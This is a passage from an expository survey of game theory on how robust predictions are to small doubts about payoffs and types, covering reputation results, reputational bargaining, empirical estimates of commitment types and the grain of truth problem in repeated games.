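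As players become more patient, robust equilibria come to support every payoff in the interior of the individually rational set. The test can therefore rule out cooperation between impatient players, but it does not predict which payoffs patient players will receive.

It also excludes the kind of doubt that reputations depend on. Chassang and Takahashi allow unusual payoffs to persist only if private information about them soon becomes public, as when one player learns a round early that the game is about to end. This rules out a player who is privately committed to tit-for-tat from the start. The doubts must also be small in every round. If payoffs could all fall to zero after some distant date, the game would in effect have a last round, and only permanent defection would be robust.

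The table sets these notions of a small doubt beside the one in the 1986 theorem.

| Source | What must be small | What can still be large | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Maskin | Prior probability of a commitment type | Length of the game | Nearly any individually rational payoff is possible despite a known last round |
| Weinstein and Yildiz | Differences in the first k orders of belief | Differences at higher orders; prior probability of unusual payoffs | Nearly any such payoff in the infinite game is the only one some nearby types can expect |
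| Kajii and Morris | Prior probability of unusual payoffs in a fixed game | Size of the change in payoffs | Staying put is robust in the attack game, and attacking is not |
| Chassang and Takahashi | Probability of unusual payoffs in each round | Size of the change in payoffs | Cooperation is robust only if a player would accept a round of exploitation |

### Which payoffs does anyone think possible?

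Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that richness is often too demanding a test. In an auction, richness requires that even an absurd bid be the best one under some possible payoffs. The bidders then can't assume that everyone knows the rules or prefers to pay less. A prediction that fails only because of such possibilities may still be a good one.

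Penta replaces the richness assumption with a restriction to payoffs the modeller considers possible. Penta starts with the actions that are dominant under some possible payoffs, adds every action that is the only best reply to some belief about payoffs and opponents playing those actions, and repeats until the set stops growing. If an action in the final set is rationalizable for a type, and is a best reply to a belief that opponents also choose from that set, then it is the only rationalizable action for some nearby type.

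Ruling out far-fetched payoffs often leaves the original problem in place. In one of Penta's examples, two people each propose 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1 as the quantity of a public good, and the average of their proposals is provided. Both want the average to match an unknown ideal. Proposing 0 is dominant when the ideal is 0, proposing 1 is dominant when the ideal is 1, and no other proposal is ever dominant. But someone who expects the other to propose 0, and thinks the ideal is equally likely to be 0 or 1/4, does best to propose 1/4. Similar beliefs justify 1/2 and 3/4, so every proposal enters the set without any far-fetched payoffs.

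Wang studies dynamic games without assuming richness, and gives an example in which the list of possible payoffs determines the prediction. Player 1 can stay out, which gives both players a payoff of 2. Otherwise each player chooses left or right without seeing the other's choice. Both get 3 if they match. If they don't, player 2 gets 0, while player 1 gets ω after choosing left and −ω after choosing right. Player 1 knows ω, and the players begin with a common belief that it is 0.

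| Values of ω that are possible in principle | What remains after allowing for nearby beliefs |
|---|---|
| 0 | Player 1 may stay out, go left or go right |
| 0 and 4 | Player 1 goes left and so does player 2 |
| 0, 4 and −4 | Player 1 may stay out, go left or go right |

If ω might be 4, left might be dominant for player 1, and the players' beliefs about each other then make left the only robust prediction. If ω might also be −4, right might be dominant too, and there is no longer a unique robust prediction. Small doubts about payoffs can therefore narrow a prediction or eliminate it, depending on which payoffs are in doubt.

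Wang also shows that, without richness, players' reasoning about surprising moves can robustly narrow predictions. Strong rationalizability requires a player surprised by a move to keep believing that the opponent is rational as long as some rational plan could explain the move. Under richness, every move has some possible payoffs that would explain it, so the requirement excludes nothing.

A modeller who gives up richness must choose which payoffs to allow, and evidence can help more with this choice than it could with the choice of plans. The modeller can reasonably rule out bidders who like paying more. Players who would rather cooperate with a defector are harder to rule out, because moderate generosity is enough to produce them, and the tit-for-tat type in the two-round dilemma needs payoffs no stranger than theirs. That type's beliefs are much less plausible than its payoffs, because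 they involve a long chain of opponents who are each nearly certain about the next.

Closeness up to order k does not depend on how probable such a chain is. Suppose an economist initially thinks the two e-mail models and common knowledge are equally likely, then finds that a player knows through 20 orders that θ is 0.4. Few exchanges of messages last that long, so the chance that either e-mail model is correct falls to about one in 500,000. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this reasoning when the economist has such a prior, but they think nobody has one in many situations.

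Their remark that players have only partly worked out their beliefs supports ignoring high orders when judging whether two types are close. It also weakens the structure theorem as an account of what real players will do. The 20-message player's beliefs beyond the twentieth order determine whether they have to attack or stay put, so a player who has never formed beliefs at those orders has no such reason to do either.

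## Which predictions hold whatever other types are possible?

Very few predictions hold across the whole universal type space, but some hold in every model that includes a particular commitment type. Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved the best-known result of this kind in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. In their games, one patient player faces a series of short-lived opponents, who each play once. Suppose these opponents give positive probability to a type that always takes the action the patient player would most like to commit to. A patient enough player then gets close to the commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium, whatever other types are possible.

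### Counting surprises

Mailath and Samuelson illustrate the result with the product-choice game. A firm chooses high or low effort while a customer chooses between a customised and a standard product. A new customer arrives each round and knows what the firm did in earlier rounds.

| | Customised | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort always gives the firm 1 more than high effort, so in a single round the firm chooses low effort, the customer chooses the standard product, and each gets 1. A customer prefers the customised product if high effort is more than 50% likely, so the firm would get 2 if it publicly committed to high effort. If customers know that the firm is normal, a patient firm can get any payoff from 1 to 2 in equilibria of the infinitely repeated game.

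Now suppose there is a 0.01 chance that the firm is committed to high effort in every round, and consider a normal firm that imitates this type. A customer who chooses the standard product must think high effort is at most 50% likely. When the firm then provides high effort, Bayes' rule divides the probability of the committed type by the probability the customer gave to high effort, which at least doubles it. The probability of the committed type starts at 0.01 and never falls while the firm provides high effort, so it can double at most six times without exceeding 1. At most six customers therefore choose the standard product. Even if they are the first six, the firm's average payoff is at least 2δ⁶, which is 1.88 if δ is 0.99 and 1.99 if δ is 0.999. Since a normal firm can imitate the committed type, no equilibrium can give it less.

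This argument establishes a minimum payoff for the firm without determining how anyone plays. Wolitzky points out that the firm need not always provide high effort in equilibrium, because another strategy may give it an even higher payoff. Customers only have to expect high effort, which they can do without concluding that the firm is committed, because they may expect high effort from a normal firm too.

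The calculation uses only the prior probability of the high-effort type. Suppose customers also think the firm might work hard for 50 rounds and then stop for good. The 51st customer may then choose the standard product, but another round of high effort rules that type out, and the customer counts as one of the six. *Reputation* (Manea 2016) states a single minimum for all type spaces that give the right type the same probability.

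Other types can raise the guarantee. A firm that chose high effort with probability two-thirds each period would still persuade customers to buy the customised product, and its payoff would average 2⅓. But customers take longer to recognise this pattern. If a type that plays this way also has probability 0.01, Mailath and Samuelson's version of the bound guarantees a firm that imitates it only about 0.7 when δ is 0.99, but 2.17 when δ is 0.999.

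In *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992), Levine and Fudenberg extended the lower bound to random plans and noisy signals, and added an upper limit. A very patient firm in the product-choice game can get no more than about 2.5, the payoff from committing to high effort just over half the time. An economist who knows only that the high-effort type is possible can therefore predict a payoff between about 2 and 2.5.

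### From some equilibrium to every equilibrium

Where Fudenberg and Maskin start with a target payoff, Levine and Fudenberg start with a type, which depends only on the stage game.

| | Fudenberg and Maskin | Levine and Fudenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment type | Chosen to fit the target payoff | The patient player's best commitment in the stage game |
| Other types | Only the normal type | Any |
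| Equilibria covered | At least one | All |
| Conclusion | Every player's payoff is near the target | The patient player gets at least nearly the commitment payoff |

The type's probability also matters much less than in Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player argument, where the required number of rounds rises tenfold if the type is ten times less likely. In the product-choice game, lowering the probability from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the maximum number of surprised customers from six to nine, and lowering it to one in a million raises the maximum to 19. Even then, the firm can guarantee itself a payoff of 1.96 when δ is 0.999. An economist who doesn't know whether the probability is one in a hundred or one in a million can therefore make nearly the same prediction in either case. For any fixed δ, however, the guarantee disappears as the probability approaches zero.

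Wolitzky notes that the prediction holds even without equilibrium play if customers respond optimally to some strategy of a normal firm, and the firm responds optimally to customers who behave this way.

For these games, the result answers much of the complaint that reputation models predict only what the modeller builds into the types. The modeller still has to argue that customers consider the right type possible, but doesn't have to defend a complete list of types. The bound weakens or fails when both players are patient, as in the case Fudenberg and Maskin studied, because a long-lived opponent may avoid the best response for fear of how the other player will react later.

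Opponents must also be able to see what the patient player does. Suppose customers first decide whether to buy, and the firm's effort becomes visible only after a purchase. Both get 0 if there is no purchase. After a purchase, high effort gives each 1, while low effort gives the firm 2 and the customer −1. Committing to high effort would earn the firm 1. But if customers expect low effort from a normal firm and think commitment unlikely, nobody buys, so the firm never gets a chance to show high effort. Mailath and Samuelson use this example, which goes back to Levine and Fudenberg, to show that the firm can earn 0 in equilibrium.

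### Customers who expect too much of a committed firm

Suppose that later customers see only a review of each round, which is good 80% of the time after high effort and 40% of the time after low effort. If they know that the firm is normal, its average payoff is at most 1.5 per round. Low effort gains the firm 1, so to deter it, each bad review must reduce the firm's later payoffs by 1/(0.8 − 0.4) = 2.5. Even with high effort, the firm gets a bad review in 20% of rounds, so it loses 0.5 per round on average. If there is also a small chance that the firm is committed to high effort, the 1992 result guarantees a patient normal firm close to 2.

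*The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong 2026) considers customers who slightly misjudge the reviews that a committed firm would get. They correctly believe that a normal firm's high effort produces good reviews with probability p, but they expect good reviews with probability p + ε from a committed firm, perhaps because they think commitment brings exceptional quality control. Vong's main theorem is that a very patient firm then gets no more in any Nash equilibrium than it could if everyone knew it was normal. In the example, the firm would again get at most 1.5, even as ε shrinks to zero.

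Vong's explanation is that no real firm can match what customers expect of a committed firm. If ε is 0.01, they expect a committed firm to get good reviews 81% of the time. A hard-working firm gets them 80% of the time, and a long record of 80% fits a hard-working normal firm slightly better than a committed one. If customers expect normal firms to work hard, the odds they give to this firm being committed fall by a factor of 100 about every 14,000 rounds.

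The order of limits matters because this decline is slow. Vong fixes ε, makes the firm as patient as necessary, and only then lets ε shrink. At ε = 0.001, the decline takes about 1.5 million rounds. A firm with any given δ cares very little about rounds that far away, so letting ε go to zero first would restore the usual result. Vong defends taking the patience limit first by arguing that reputation results are themselves predictions about very patient players.

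Vong also proves that the gain survives if customers consider some version of the committed firm whose signals a real firm could match. For example, it survives if customers expect good reviews 79% of the time, since a normal firm can produce that rate by working hard in 97.5% of rounds. The gain can collapse only if customers give at least a small probability to a view of the signals on which normal behaviour explains the evidence better than commitment does, whatever the firm does. This can happen with random plans too. If some reviews go missing for reasons outside the firm's control, customers might expect a committed firm to have slightly more missing reviews than any firm actually has.

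However, counting surprises contradicts the theorem in the product-choice example. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the normal firm always works hard. Customers who choose the standard product think high effort is at most 50% likely, so they expect a good review only about 60% of the time. The true rate of 80% is much closer to the 81% they expect from a committed firm, so in these rounds the probability of commitment grows by a geometric average of at least 9%. When customers choose the customised product, it shrinks by at most 0.03% on average. Since this probability can never exceed 1, customers can choose the standard product in only about one round in 270 over the long run. A patient enough firm could therefore get about 1.99 by always working hard, so no equilibrium can hold its payoff to 1.5.

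Customers may well become sure that the firm is not committed, as Vong argues. But their doubts about its commitment grow only while they expect a normal firm to work hard, and while they expect that, they buy the customised product anyway. If they stop expecting hard work, good reviews soon lead them to think again that the firm might be committed.

Mailath and Samuelson describe a similar case in which customers see the firm's effort but also get an independent report on its type in every round. These reports eventually reveal that a normal firm is normal, but its reputation can still be valuable. If each report is right 60% of the time, a very patient firm is guaranteed a payoff of about 1.77. At 70% the guarantee falls to 1.02, and at 80% it is worthless. The guarantee rises back toward 2 as the reports become uninformative.

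Vong's proof seems to go wrong in claiming that the firm can't earn more than 1.5 if customers lose almost nothing, on average, by not responding optimally to a normal firm. Customers could reward an exceptionally good record by continuing to buy the customised product while the firm slacks off. Such rewards can replace the punishments that keep the firm's payoff down to 1.5, even when the rewards are so rare that customers lose almost nothing on average.

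Larger mistakes can still matter. If customers expect a committed firm to get good reviews 90% of the time, the same calculation guarantees the firm a payoff of no more than about 1, which it could get without a reputation. The bound therefore holds despite tiny errors, but it requires customers to read the signals approximately correctly.

### Signals with more than one meaning

In the review example, customers who predict the reviews correctly also know how hard the firm is working. *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring* (Deb and Ishii, 2025) studies customers who don't know what the signals mean. For example, customers might see that a firm has an eco-label but not know how strict the label's standards are.

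In their simplest example, good behaviour under one set of standards produces exactly the same signals as bad behaviour under another. A normal firm that always behaves well may then look like a normal firm that always behaves badly under the other standards. However long the record, it never changes the relative odds of these two explanations:

- The firm is committed to good behaviour, and the first standards apply.
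- The firm is normal and behaves badly, and the second standards apply.

If the first explanation starts out sufficiently less likely than the second, there is an equilibrium in which normal firms always behave badly and customers never buy, however patient the firm is. Customers predict the signals correctly, so good behaviour never surprises them.

Deb and Ishii restore the guarantee with types that also teach customers what the signals mean. If there are m possible sets of standards, such a type spends m rounds on actions that help to reveal which one applies, then one round on the action the firm wants a reputation for. It repeats this cycle, adding one more round of the desired action each time. The revealing rounds become so rare that they barely lower a patient firm's payoff.

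This works if, for any two sets of standards, some action under the first produces signals that no behaviour under the second could produce. A patient firm then gets at least close to its commitment payoff under the true standards, whatever other types are possible. Types that repeat the same action in every round, or that reveal the standards only at the beginning, are not enough in general.

The guarantee is as robust to additional types as Levine and Fudenberg's, but it requires a less plausible type. Customers are more likely to imagine a firm that always works hard than one that follows this particular schedule of revealing actions forever.

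### What a bargainer can guarantee

Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, assumes much less about what players know. Two equally patient players bargain over a dollar. One announces a schedule of demands and then has some chance of being bound to follow it. She knows only that her opponent is rational and gives at least probability ε to her following the schedule. He may believe anything about what she will do otherwise, and the two need not be playing an equilibrium. The largest share she can guarantee herself is

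1 / (1 − ln ε).

If ε is 0.01, ln ε is about −4.605, so she can guarantee 1/5.605, or about 18 cents. She can guarantee about 30 cents if ε is 1 in 10, and about 7 cents even if ε is one in a million.

To secure this share, she demands 18 cents at first and raises the demand at the discount rate to compensate for delay, until it reaches the whole dollar. Her opponent holds out longest if he thinks that, unless she is bound to her demands, she will give in and let him have the whole dollar at a rate just high enough to make waiting worthwhile. He would accept her demand if he expected her to give in more slowly, and if he expected her to give in faster, her failure to do so would convince him sooner that she is bound.

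The formula follows from this worst case. Let u be her first demand and r the discount rate. When her demand has risen to d, she must seem to give in at a rate of r/d to keep him waiting. These rates add up to 1/u − 1 over the time her demand takes to reach the whole dollar. He becomes certain that she is bound when the total reaches −ln ε, or 4.605 in the example. Setting 1/u − 1 equal to 4.605 gives u = 1/5.605. If her first demand is any smaller, he becomes certain while she is still asking for less than the whole dollar, and he accepts because waiting would only make the offer worse.

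If she had to announce a constant demand instead of a rising one, she could guarantee only about 7 cents when ε is 0.01. When both players may be bound by their announcements, each can guarantee nearly the same share as before if the other's chance of being bound is small.

Her opponent must still assign probability ε to the schedule she announces, so this approach also needs an assumption about types. It requires no agreement about the rest of the prior, but it gives only a minimum share. Wolitzky shows that any larger share short of the whole dollar is also consistent with what she knows.

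## What reasons have been given for preferring some types to others?

Even these guarantees depend on one particular type, so a modeller needs a reason to include it and, in many games, a reason to exclude others. Researchers have looked for such reasons in the simplicity of plans, in what players would choose to imitate or commit to, in data on how people behave, and in the idea that players' beliefs should allow for rational opponents.

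### Plans with short memories

In 1978 Robert Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, with help from Jonathan Cave, studied an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players can react only to the opponent's last move, so each player has only eight plans. Repeatedly removing plans that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse leaves only tit-for-tat. They found this by calculation, and nobody had a theory to explain it.

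In *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, Aumann and Sorin (1989) looked for a theory in which cooperation arises without a specially chosen cooperative type. Their commitment types are plans with bounded recall, which respond only to the opponent's last few moves. A plan with recall zero plays the same action in every round, and tit-for-tat has recall one.

Their theorem covers two-player games with common interests, where one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. Each player has a small chance of being committed to a plan whose recall does not exceed a fixed limit. Every plan with recall zero must have positive probability, but the modeller can otherwise choose the probabilities freely. As the game becomes longer (or the players more patient) and commitment less likely, equilibria without randomisation exist, and the payoffs in all of them approach the best pair.

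For example, suppose two players each choose A or B in every round. Both get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. The only commitment types are players who always choose A and players who always choose B. Suppose normal players were expected to choose B in every round. If player 1 chose A in the first round instead, player 2 would conclude that player 1 was committed to A, and would choose A from then on. Player 1 would lose 1 point in the first round and gain 1 in every later round. As long as player 2 is very unlikely to be committed to B, this is profitable in any game of more than two rounds, so normal players would not both choose B in every round.

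If longer recall is possible, player 2 may have to experiment to find out which plan player 1 is following. A committed player with bounded recall soon forgets these experiments, so player 2 loses at most a fixed number of points from them, which hardly matters in a long game.

Without the limit on memory, an experiment can be much more expensive. Aumann and Sorin show this with the following game:

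| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Suppose normal players always choose Middle. Player 1 might try to reach the payoffs of 3 by always playing Top, hoping that player 2 will respond with Left. But player 1 could also be a grudge-holder, who plays Top until player 2 plays Left and then plays Bottom forever. Player 2 can get 1 per round by staying with Middle. Left would yield 3 in every round against a player who always plays Top, but 3 only once against a grudge-holder. In a long game, player 2 therefore stays with Middle if the grudge-holder is more than twice as likely as the player who always plays Top. Player 1 then gains nothing by playing Top, and both players continue to get 2 per round.

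The grudge-holder's plan is strange, but a machine with only two internal states could carry it out, the same number that tit-for-tat needs. This example refutes an early conjecture, mentioned by Aumann and Sorin, that limiting the complexity of the machines would be enough to ensure cooperation. Their theorem depends on limiting what a committed player remembers about the opponent's moves. If committed players can also react to their own past moves, they can hold a grudge by playing Bottom whenever they played Bottom in the previous round. With three players, two of them can use each other's moves to remember a grudge against the third. A modeller who prefers simple types must therefore decide what counts as simple, and in this game that decision affects the prediction.

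The theorem also doesn't cover most of the games in which reputation matters. The prisoner's dilemma does not have common interests, because each player's highest payoff comes from exploiting the other. The battle of the sexes, where two players want to coordinate but disagree about which outcome is better, may have no equilibrium without randomisation. Each player could get their preferred outcome by imitating a type that insists on it, but they can't both succeed.

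Even in games with common interests, the result fails if players randomise. Suppose both players get 1 if they choose Top and Left, and 0 otherwise. Aumann and Sorin construct an equilibrium in which the average payoff is only about 3/4, and they report that randomised equilibria can produce any average payoff from 0 to 1. When normal players choose their first move at random, that move no longer reveals that a player is committed.

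### Letting players choose whom to imitate

When players' interests conflict, a modeller could include many commitment types and let the players choose which to imitate. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, do this for two equally patient players who bargain while they play a repeated game. In each round, both choose an action and demand a payoff for the rest of the game. Either can accept the other's demand at any time, and a binding contract then fixes their payoffs permanently. At the start, each player announces a commitment type. Committed players announce their type truthfully, while normal players can claim to be any of the commitment types.

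The list must include one particular type for each player, based on John Nash's 1953 theory of bargaining. In that theory, each player first chooses a threat to carry out if the players fail to agree. The players then choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the payoffs from those threats. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, both threaten to defect, which would give each player 1. The product of their gains is largest when both get 5. The required type therefore defects, demands 5 in every round, and never accepts less.

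Abreu and Pearce prove that if both players' chances of being committed fall towards zero at comparable rates, payoffs in every equilibrium approach those Nash proposed. The other types on the list can follow complicated plans, and the relative probabilities of the types don't affect the limit.

To see why, suppose player 1 imitates the required type, while player 2 imitates a type who defects and demands 5.5. That demand would leave player 1 with 2.5. Each now waits for the other to give in:

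- Player 2 gets 1 per round while waiting instead of the 5 on offer, and would gain only 0.5 per round if player 1 gave in. If r is the discount rate, player 2 is willing to wait only if player 1 seems to be giving in at a rate of 4r/0.5 = 8r.
- Player 1 gives up 1.5 per round by waiting and would gain 2.5 per round if player 2 gave in. A rate of 1.5r/2.5 = 0.6r is enough to keep player 1 waiting.

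Since player 2 expects player 1 to give in soon, player 2 quickly becomes convinced that a player 1 who holds out is committed. Player 1 becomes convinced about player 2 much more slowly. A normal player gives in once sure of facing a committed opponent, and in equilibrium both players must reach that point at the same time. This is possible only if a normal player 2 is very likely to give in immediately, so that holding out even briefly is strong evidence of commitment. If each announcement leaves a 0.01 chance that the player really is committed, player 2 gives in at once with probability

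1 − 0.01/0.01^(0.6/8) ≈ 0.986.

This probability approaches 1 as commitment becomes rarer. Each player can therefore guarantee themselves nearly 5 by imitating the required type. No agreement gives one player more than 5 without giving the other less than 5, so both get about 5.

The contracts are essential to this result because a player who accepts one knows exactly what it is worth. Abreu and Pearce point out that without contracts, two players who reveal that they are normal return to the ordinary repeated game, with all its equilibria.

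### Tough types and soft types

The truthful announcements are also essential. Wolitzky (2011) removes them in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts* and finds that almost any efficient agreement is again possible. In the main example, a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. If the only commitment type is a tough player who defects and demands 1, both normal players get 1 in every equilibrium.

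Wolitzky then adds a soft type, who defects and demands 1 like the tough type, but at some random time gives in and accepts any nonnegative offer. Nobody can tell the two types apart until the soft player gives in. Normal players can prove at the start that they are normal, so a player who doesn't appears to be either tough or soft.

Suppose that one in every K committed players is tough and the others are soft. An opponent could accept the player's demand for 1, which also leaves the opponent 1, or demand 2 and hope that the player is soft. Soft players give in just often enough to make waiting worthwhile until time (ln K)/r, when the opponent becomes certain that the player is tough. By then, discounting has reduced the value of an agreement worth 1 to 1/K. A normal player who imitates a tough one therefore gets at most 1/K, and prefers to accept any agreement worth more.

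As a result, every efficient agreement that gives both players between 1/K and 2 − 1/K can arise in equilibrium. If K is 100, one player might get just over 0.01 and the other almost 1.99. With a discount rate of 5% per year, a normal player who imitated a tough one would have to hold out for about 92 years. Any division between 0.5 and 1.5 is possible even if only half of the people who look tough are soft, which may seem more likely than the 99% implied by a K of 100.

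In the general theorem, Wolitzky starts with any prior and adds soft counterparts of its types. The total probability of commitment stays the same, and no type's probability falls by more than a fixed factor K. Greater patience doesn't restore the prediction, because the opponent then holds out proportionally longer. A patient firm facing short-lived customers doesn't have this problem, since it cares much less about a delay than they do.

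In this setting, the prediction depends on which types are possible and on how common tough types are compared with soft types who look like them. Abreu and Pearce's result still holds if soft types are rare enough, but Wolitzky leaves open how rare they must be.

### Letting committed players choose their demands

So far, committed players have had no choices. In *Optimally Stubborn*, Sanktjohanser (2025) studies "stubborn" players, who choose a demand knowing that they won't be able to back down later. A political leader might be in this position if voters would punish a retreat. Sanktjohanser's example is the "red lines" that Theresa May announced during the Brexit negotiations. Two players simultaneously demand shares of a dollar. If the demands add up to more than a dollar, each player waits for the other to give in. Normal players can give in at any time, but stubborn ones never do.

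Sanktjohanser finds that when stubborn players are rare, letting them choose their demands widens the range of predicted payoffs, although one might expect them to narrow it by avoiding demands that serve them badly. Even if both players behave in the same way, their expected payoffs can be anywhere between 0 and 1/2.

In one equilibrium, each player has a 0.1 chance of being stubborn, and both normal and stubborn players randomise between demanding 1/3 and demanding 4/5. The expected payoff is about 0.37 for a normal player and about 0.36 for a stubborn one. If stubborn players are extremely rare, these demands yield about 0.41 for each type. An equilibrium with demands of 1/10 and 19/20 would yield only about 0.14, because delay would destroy most of the dollar's value.

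A player could try to escape by demanding 1/2. But if an opponent who has demanded 4/5 assumes that anyone making an unexpected demand is normal, the opponent will wait for the player to give in. In the equilibrium with demands of 1/3 and 4/5, a normal player who switched to 1/2 would therefore expect only about 0.34.

This resembles the problem in Fudenberg and Maskin's Theorem 4, where the equilibrium depends on what players believe about someone who deviates. If players must assign some probability to an unexpected demand coming from a stubborn player, everyone demands 1/2 in the only symmetric equilibrium where normal and stubborn players make the same demands. If some players always demand 1/2, equilibria of this kind also converge to equal division as the chance of meeting any committed player goes to zero. To get a sharp prediction, the modeller must either restrict beliefs or put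 back a type with a fixed demand.

Stubborn players can also reveal themselves by asking for less. If half of all players are stubborn, then in one equilibrium stubborn players demand 1/3 and normal players 4/5. Stubborn players ask for less because they can't give in later if the demands conflict. Delay then occurs only between two normal players, so holding out is a sign of being normal, whereas in most reputation models it is a sign of commitment.

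Two other papers derive the types from the population as a whole. Abreu and Pearce's *A Behavioral Model of Bargaining with Endogenous Types* defines committed players as people who concede more slowly than the average person in the economy. *Evolutionary Stability in a Reputational Model of Bargaining* assumes that more sophisticated behaviour lowers rational players' payoffs, perhaps only slightly, and selects the types found in evolutionarily stable populations. The modeller must still decide how much more slowly committed players concede in the first paper and which plans compete in the second.

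### Measuring how people play

Economists could try to avoid these choices by estimating from data how common each type is. For a repeated game, they can list some candidate plans, assume that people occasionally make mistakes, and find the mixture of plans that best explains the moves they observe. Suppose people depart from their plan 5% of the time. If a player returns to cooperation right after the opponent does, that move favours tit-for-tat over permanent punishment by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. The method can find only plans on the list, so economists still have to choose which types to include.

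Imitation is a more serious problem, because normal player 1s in the 1982 model behave like tit-for-tat players for most of a long game. An economist using this method might conclude that nearly everyone plays tit-for-tat, even if only one player in a hundred is committed to it. The last round is more informative, because a normal player always defects then, whereas a tit-for-tat player cooperates if the opponent has just cooperated. But each player provides only one such observation per game. If none of 300 players cooperates in that situation, the true share of tit-for-tat players could still be about 1%.

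Experimenters can instead introduce committed players themselves. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer, 2008) did this in laboratory bargaining games and found that subjects imitated the obstinate types. This supports the main mechanism of reputation models and confirms that imitation makes obstinate people hard to count, but it doesn't show how many people are obstinate outside the laboratory.

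Outside the laboratory, Send and Serena (2021) examined millions of eBay negotiations in *An Empirical Analysis of Stubborn Bargaining*. They call a seller stubborn if the seller repeats a price. Sellers who were stubborn in the past are more likely to be stubborn again, as expected if stubbornness is partly a fixed trait. But they also describe stubbornness as exploitative and vengeful, which suggests that sellers adjust it to the buyer. A normal seller who wanted a reputation for toughness would also repeat a price, so the data measure how common stubborn behaviour is but not how many sellers could never back down.

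Data of this kind can still show which theoretical results are relevant. Sanktjohanser notes that many eBay negotiations end in disagreement after a delay, which is hard to explain if stubborn players are very rare. Abreu and Pearce predict what happens as committed players become very rare, so their result may not apply to such a market.

### Beliefs that allow for rational opponents

Another approach is to ask what players must believe to learn how their opponents behave. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games in which players begin with beliefs about each other's plans, update them by Bayes' rule, and always choose a best reply. If each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the opponent's actual plan, play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

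If the opponent is also rational, their plan is a best reply to their own beliefs. A suitable set of plans must therefore include the plans that are optimal for players who believe their opponents' plans come from that set, and a modeller can test any proposed type space against this requirement.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small set of plans for the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. Under each plan, a player cooperates until a set round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One plan has no set round, so the player defects only after the opponent does. A player who expects the opponent to follow one of these plans does best by following one too. Two such players either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever, depending on their priors.

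Adding tit-for-tat to the set makes it fail. Suppose a patient player is 90% sure that the opponent is about to defect for good, and otherwise expects tit-for-tat. Defecting now gains the player 1 point either way. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, the player also loses 5 points in the next round through retaliation, but the expected loss is only 0.5 points, so the player defects. If the opponent then turns out to have cooperated, they must be playing tit-for-tat, and the player does best to start cooperating again. No plan in the set defects first and later returns to cooperation.

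In 1997 John Nachbar proved that many larger sets fail in a similar way. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the coins match while player 2 wins if they don't. If player 1's best reply to their beliefs is a plan that never randomises, player 2 could follow the reverse plan, which shows the opposite of player 1's plan in every round. The reverse plan is hardly more complicated than player 1's own plan, but player 1 always loses to it. Player 1 can't have learned to predict it, because they would then start winning. A set that contains the reverse of every plan in it therefore can't both contain the players' best replies and consist only of plans that they can learn to predict.

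Leike and colleagues overcome this obstacle by allowing a special kind of randomisation. The plans in their set are computer programs that can consult a "reflective oracle". The oracle reports whether a given program will output 1 with more than a given probability, even if that program also consults the oracle. If the program's probability of outputting 1 exactly equals the given probability, the oracle can answer at random.

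Suppose a program uses an oracle to find out which of its two outputs, 0 or 1, is more likely, and then produces the other. If the oracle always gives the same answer, that answer is false. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program produces each output half the time, and neither answer contradicts this. Randomizing also handles reverse plans in matching pennies, because the opposite of a fair coin toss is another fair coin toss, which doesn't reliably beat anyone.

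The resulting set contains every computable plan and best replies to a very wide range of priors over the set. No computer could carry out all of these plans exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approximate a reflective oracle more and more closely, but nobody can tell from the program's current answer how close that answer is.

Players who don't know what game they are in may not learn to act well, even with a grain of truth. A player who thinks an action might cause a permanent loss may never try it, and so never discover that it is safe. Player 2 in Aumann and Sorin's example avoids Left for the same reason. Leike and colleagues therefore prove convergence for players who use Thompson sampling, repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and acting for a while as if it were true. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable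 Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that this did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem, in which players always choose a best reply, and they solve that problem for repeated games that the players know.

These results explain how rational players could learn to predict each other without assuming from the start that the players are in equilibrium, but they don't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. In the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient players could converge to cooperation, permanent defection or an arrangement that favors one player, depending on their priors. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), establishes the grain of truth for every prior in a broad class, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them.

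A natural candidate is a universal prior, which favours simple plans by giving a program of n bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ. But a program's length depends on the programming language (formally, the reference machine). Translating programs from one general-purpose language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, so the weights in the two languages differ by at most a fixed factor. That factor can be large, and in some games even a small factor can change the prediction.

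In the game with the grudge-holder, suppose the only other commitment type always plays Top. If the grudge-holder's program is two bits shorter than the other type's, the grudge-holder is four times as likely as the other type. Player 2 then won't risk Left, and the players' payoffs can remain at 2 each. If the grudge-holder's program is two bits longer, player 2 will risk Left, so player 1 can do better by playing Top.

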